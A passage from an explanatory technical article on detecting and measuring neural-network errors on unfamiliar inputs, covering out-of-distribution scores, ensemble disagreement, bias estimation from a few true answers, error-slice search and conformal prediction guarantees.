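The range from 0% to 66% corresponds to the smallest of the three parts. That part still matters most to someone choosing one copy, provided they have a test that reveals the difference.

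The studies also differ in what their networks have in common. The BERT copies shared their pretrained weights and fine-tuning examples, so either could have caused the shared errors. Language models from different companies usually have different weights, but they probably learned from much of the same text. The AI weather models, which tended to miss the same records, had different designs but were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather. A comparison that varies more of these factors can show that more of the error is specific to one of them.

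Whether copies share an error also affects how to fix it. Retraining and keeping the best copy would have raised accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 19% to 66%, but on passives only from 1% to 4%. McCoy and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of sentence structures or using models with a stronger inductive bias towards grammar, either of which could change what all the copies learn.

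## Detecting the error before the true answer is known

Researchers could measure most of the errors described so far because they already had the true answers. Someone who applies a network to new inputs often learns the true answers much later or never. That person would like to know whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the network's answer is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low. These are different questions. For example, a ReLU network gives correct answers far outside its training interval if the true curve is straight there, and every network gets some familiar inputs wrong.

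| Method | Is the input unfamiliar? | Is the answer wrong? | In which direction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the training examples | Often | Only if unfamiliar inputs get worse answers | No |
| The network's own confidence | Partly | Partly | No |
| Disagreement between several networks | Partly | Only the random part of the error | No |
| True answers for some of the new inputs | Not needed | Yes, on average | Yes, on average |

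### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most detection methods calculate one number per input and flag the input if this score passes a threshold. For a classifier with a raw output ℓ_c for each class c, two common scores are

confidence = the largest of exp(ℓ_c) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_C)]

energy score = log[exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_C)]

Inputs with low energy scores are treated as unfamiliar. Raw outputs of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a confidence of 88%, because confidence depends only on the differences between outputs. Their energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1, and the first is lower because that input activates both classes weakly.

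Other scores use the learned representation z. The simplest is its length, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have smaller features, which Müller and Hein found to be false for many photographs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the nearest class:

D² = the smallest value over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean representation of class c and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to measuring each deviation in standard deviations. A deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to D² for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

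The Q-residual is the part of an input's description that the main directions of the training data cannot reproduce. Let x be the description, μ the training mean and W a matrix whose columns are the few directions in which the training data vary most. Then

x̂ = μ + (x − μ)WWᵀ

Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_p − x̂_p)²

Suppose the training descriptions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the mean is (2, 2) and the one main direction is the diagonal. The point (3, 1) deviates from the mean at right angles to the diagonal, so its reconstruction is (2, 2) and Q is 2. For (10, 10), Q is zero even though the point is far beyond the examples, because the Q-residual detects new combinations but not larger amounts of a familiar one.

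Wong and Yang calculated the Q-residual of each atom in the simulation that produced false reactions. When a hydrogen atom moved from its oxygen to a chlorine, its Q-residual rose beyond two standard deviations, while the reaction was not noticeable in the total energy. The hydrogen then moved to another oxygen. This was also wrong, but its Q-residual fell again because the fine-tuning data contained many oxygen-hydrogen bonds. Wong and Yang therefore call the Q-residual "strictly an outlier detector".

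### How well the scores work

Researchers usually judge a score by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores on five image classifiers. The table shows four of them, the first trained on CIFAR-100 and the others on ImageNet. ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
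| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Energy score | 80.3% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.3% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 81.5% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

The worst result comes partly from a lack of reference images. The nearest-neighbour score used only 1% of the ImageNet training images for comparison, and it reached 77.8% on ViT when it used all of them.

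Yang and colleagues' method, CORE, splits z into a part along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder. For familiar images of one class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction. CORE adds the energy score to a measure of how well a new image's remainder matches that direction, so either term can make the image look suspicious. CORE performed best on all three ImageNet models, but another combination beat it on both CIFAR-100 models.

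Even with the architecture fixed, which detection score works best depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Detection improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly above that. The pairing of training method and score explained 21% of the variation in the results, far more than either did alone. A user who retrains a network with a better method should therefore test the detector again.

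The scores did much worse on materials. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of them on graph networks that predict crystal properties, withholding groups such as oxides or cubic crystals from training. The best score averaged 53.1%. To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to tell withheld from familiar crystals using the networks' representations, which requires examples of both. It averaged about 60% for networks that predict refractive index or shear modulus, but only about 50% for the other three properties, where the representations apparently no longer distinguished the two groups. For example, a network might predict a crystal's resistance to compression from its density and average bond stiffness without representing its symmetry.

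These results are less bad than they look, because the withheld crystals were often no harder to predict. The networks made larger errors on them in only 153 of the 264 tests. In the other tests, failing to flag the withheld crystals would not have harmed a user. Among the 153, the best score improved by about 18 percentage points with each doubling of the ratio of errors on withheld crystals to errors on familiar ones. But when Yu and colleagues used the scores to discard the most suspicious predictions, even the best score achieved on average only 37% of the possible improvement over discarding at random.

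### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Krumpl and colleagues also separately measured how well a score detects unfamiliar images and how well it detects mistakes on familiar ones. GRAM, one of the scores in the table below, uses statistics from the network's early to late layers.

| Score | Right from wrong answers, familiar images only | Unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images from misclassified ones |
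| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM detected unfamiliar images well but was useless for finding mistakes on familiar ones. Confidence was the best of the three at finding such mistakes, and for the same reason it often flagged difficult familiar images as unfamiliar. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also distinguishes the two tasks and describes SIRC, a method that combines several scores to filter out unreliable predictions.

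Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the confusion is built into classifiers. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so pictures of dogs got nearly the same representations as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes only 53.7% of the time. The opposite error occurs with ImageNet photographs that show several objects. The photographs are familiar, but the classifier's output is uncertain because there are several objects it could name, and scores based on that output barely distinguished them from images of new classes (about 60%).

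The argument is convincing against using these scores to detect a change in the data. It matters less to a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, because low confidence in an ambiguous photograph is still a useful warning. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the scores may even have suited such a user. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed. More than 95% of the pairs from another dataset also passed, but that dataset contains the same kind of question, so the model may have judged most of those pairs correctly.

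Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes for a collection of unrelated images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of new objects, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

### Five networks that agree

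Suppose five networks predict 24, 23, 25, 24 and 24 when the true answer is 36. The predictions have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of √(2/5), or about 0.6. Their errors are −12, −13, −11, −12 and −12, with a mean of −12.

The true answer, 36, does not enter the calculation of the standard deviation. If it were 24, the networks would disagree just as much but be almost exactly right. Disagreement therefore measures only the variance and cannot reveal a bias that the networks share. Agreement-on-the-line has the same weakness.

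An ensemble is still useful where the random seed matters, as it did for the BERT copies. But disagreement can shrink for reasons unrelated to accuracy on new inputs. Li and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the last layer of an image classifier that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks, keeping the rest of the network fixed. More training images reduced this uncertainty but made the classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was close to the level of a single network. If the whole network is retrained for each copy, the copies can continue to disagree outside the training data however many ordinary examples they share.

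### Finding the direction from a few true answers

None of these scores indicates whether a prediction is too high or too low. Sometimes the direction of the error follows from a known mechanism, as when a ReLU network continues an upward-bending curve in a straight line and so predicts too low. When no such mechanism is known, the user needs the true answers for some of the new inputs to determine the direction.

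If the signed errors have a standard deviation s, the average of n independent errors is uncertain by about s/√n. A roughly four-in-five chance of detecting a bias of size b requires about 8(s/b)² true answers. When s is 3, a bias of −12 is obvious after two or three true answers, while a bias of −1 takes about 72 to detect.

Wong and Yang had between 3 and 11 usable snapshots for each model whose average energy error they reported. This was enough to show that the original model's energies were too low, but the smallest sample is hard to interpret. It gave an average error of −18 meV per atom for one naively fine-tuned model, a larger error than before fine-tuning. The usable snapshots were also not a random selection, because some of the DFT calculations had not converged. The direction of the error differed between materials too, as the naively fine-tuned model's energies were 1.5 meV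 per atom too high in a second, water-based liquid.

With a few more true answers, one can plot the signed error against distance from the training data and fit a line:

signed error = a + b · distance

The uncertainty of the slope b is about s/(√n · σ_d), where σ_d is the standard deviation of the distances. With s = 3 and 20 cases spread evenly over distances from 0 to 10, the uncertainty is 0.23, so a slope of −1 would be clearly different from zero. If all 20 cases were spread evenly between 4 and 6, the uncertainty would be 1.16, and the same slope could be due to chance. Estimating the softening scale of simulated atoms takes even fewer calculations, because a single structure provides forces on all its atoms, though these forces are not independent.

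Researchers must choose the cases before anyone sees the true answers, preferably at random within each range of distances, since distance is known in advance. Checking only the answers that later turned out to be surprising would introduce bias. Plotting the error against the true value would too, because even an ideal forecast of the average falls short of the highest outcomes, such as record temperatures.

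### Searching for groups with a common error

Distance doesn't help if the errors are concentrated in a group that nobody thought to examine, such as photographs taken at night. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, searches for such groups automatically. It represents each image using a second network trained on images and captions, then looks for clusters of images with similar representations, true labels and classifier predictions. Because the second network also represents text, Domino can suggest a phrase to describe each cluster. In its developers' tests, it recovered 36% of 1,235 known groups. A successor, PlaneSpot, searches a two-dimensional map of the images instead.

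Such searches need far more labels than estimating an average does. If a group makes up 1% of the cases, a random sample needs about 2,000 labelled cases to include 20 from the group. A search cannot find a group that is missing from the labelled data.

The search can also flag groups that have no systematic error. Suppose the errors are pure noise with a standard deviation of 3. The average error of 20 cases has a standard deviation of about 0.67. If a program examines 1,000 separate groups of this size and reports the one with the highest average, that average will be about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or 2.2. The same effect makes an agent overestimate the value of the action it chooses. Using half of the labels for the search and the other half for a test exposes these false findings. In the second half, the average error of a group flagged by chance should be within about 0.67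 of zero, while a group with a real systematic error should still show it.

### Measurements inside the network

One can also try to predict from familiar data alone which networks will do badly on unfamiliar data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with many settings. They then froze each network, trained a new last layer to recognise the classes of another dataset and measured the network's accuracy on that dataset. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a poor predictor of accuracy on the other dataset.

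The number of directions in which the representations of one class vary was a better guide. A simple version of this measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

where the λs are the variances along the main directions. Four equal variances give 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because nearly all of the variation is in one direction. The effective dimension that Chou and colleagues prefer gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating the classes. Networks with a lower effective dimension transferred worse to new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialised too narrowly in the features that separate the training classes.

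They then applied the measure and a related one to published ImageNet models with an older version and a newer, more accurate one. For 14 of the 20 architectures they examined, the measures predicted which version would do better on other datasets, and these predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Across all 20 architectures, the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37% of the time. However, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), so the result is weaker evidence for the measures than it seems. The measures beat that rule because of a single architecture, for which they correctly predicted that the newer version would do better. For the largest vision transformer, only one of their nine predictions was correct. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are more convincing.

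The measure is of limited use even there. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and altered the pictures with noise or blur, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a high effective dimension and transfer badly, so the measure is only useful for comparing trained networks of similar accuracy. It also ranks whole networks and does not identify which inputs they will get wrong or in which direction.

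For language models, Chou and colleagues cite work that predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from attention patterns on familiar ones. The direction that partly predicted which wordings would lead a fine-tuned model to give harmful answers could also serve this purpose, but researchers needed harmful answers to other questions to find it. They can also use the inductive bias probe to test a network before use, if they can specify the state on which the right answers should depend.

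### What the training data cannot settle

As described in the first section, functions that agree on the training data can differ by any amount outside it. A score calculated without new true answers is the same whichever of these functions is true, so we cannot use it to tell whether an answer is wrong unless we assume something about how the true function behaves outside the training data.

A few measurements just outside the training data can do much more than many inside it. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate functions that are nearly equal inside and diverge outside. With n_V measurements in a strip beyond the edge, a root-mean-square difference of Δ between the candidates there and noise of standard deviation σ, the best test picks the right one with probability

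Φ(√n_V · Δ / 2σ)

If the difference between the candidates grows by 2 for each unit of distance, a strip 0.87 wide has Δ = 1. With σ = 1, 16 measurements spread evenly over the strip identify the right candidate about 98% of the time. Inside the training window, where the difference might be only 0.01, the same accuracy would take at least 160,000 measurements. But the test can only be used to choose between two candidates that somebody has proposed.

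### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a network's answer that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For example, the network can be tested on 99 calibration cases that it was not trained on and whose true answers are known. If q is the 90th smallest of its absolute errors on these cases, then for a new case the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q contains the truth with a probability of at least 90%.

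The proof assumes only that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however good or bad the network is, although a bad one gets wide intervals. A 90% interval of finite width needs at least nine calibration cases.

The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If a difficult group makes up 5% of them, the intervals could miss every case in the group and still contain the truth 90% of the time overall. The guarantee can also fail when the new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. If the five networks that predicted about 24 had calibration errors of up to 2, the interval would run from 22 to 26, far from the true value of 36. If the calibration and new distributions differ by at most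 δ in the probability they assign to any event, the coverage is at least 90% − δ. When the distributions do not overlap, δ is 1 and there is no guarantee.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction for one kind of shift. They weight each calibration case by w(x), the frequency of such inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old. This requires knowing w and assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. The new case gets a weight too, and if its share of the total exceeds 10%, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. With 99 calibration cases of average weight 1, a new case of weight 10 has a share of 9% and gets a finite interval, but one of weight 20 has a share of 17% and gets an infinite one. An input that never occurred in the old data has an infinite weight, so for true extrapolation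 the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which contains the true answer but gives no information about it.

Calibration cases from the new conditions can restore a useful interval and show the direction of the error. With 19 such cases, the signed error of a new case has a 90% chance of lying between their smallest and largest signed errors, again because every rank is equally likely. If those errors range from −14 to −10, a prediction of 24 gives an interval from 34 to 38, which contains the true 36. This works only if the new case is exchangeable with the 19, so it fails if conditions keep changing.

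In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the intervals after every case to handle changing conditions. With a target of 10% misses, the method widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit, and one miss offsets nine hits. The share of misses then approaches 10% in the long run for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. The user has to learn each true answer soon after the prediction, which is easy for tomorrow's temperature but not for the climate decades from now. The method doesn't guarantee any single interval, and after a sudden change it may miss many cases in a row before its intervals are wide enough.
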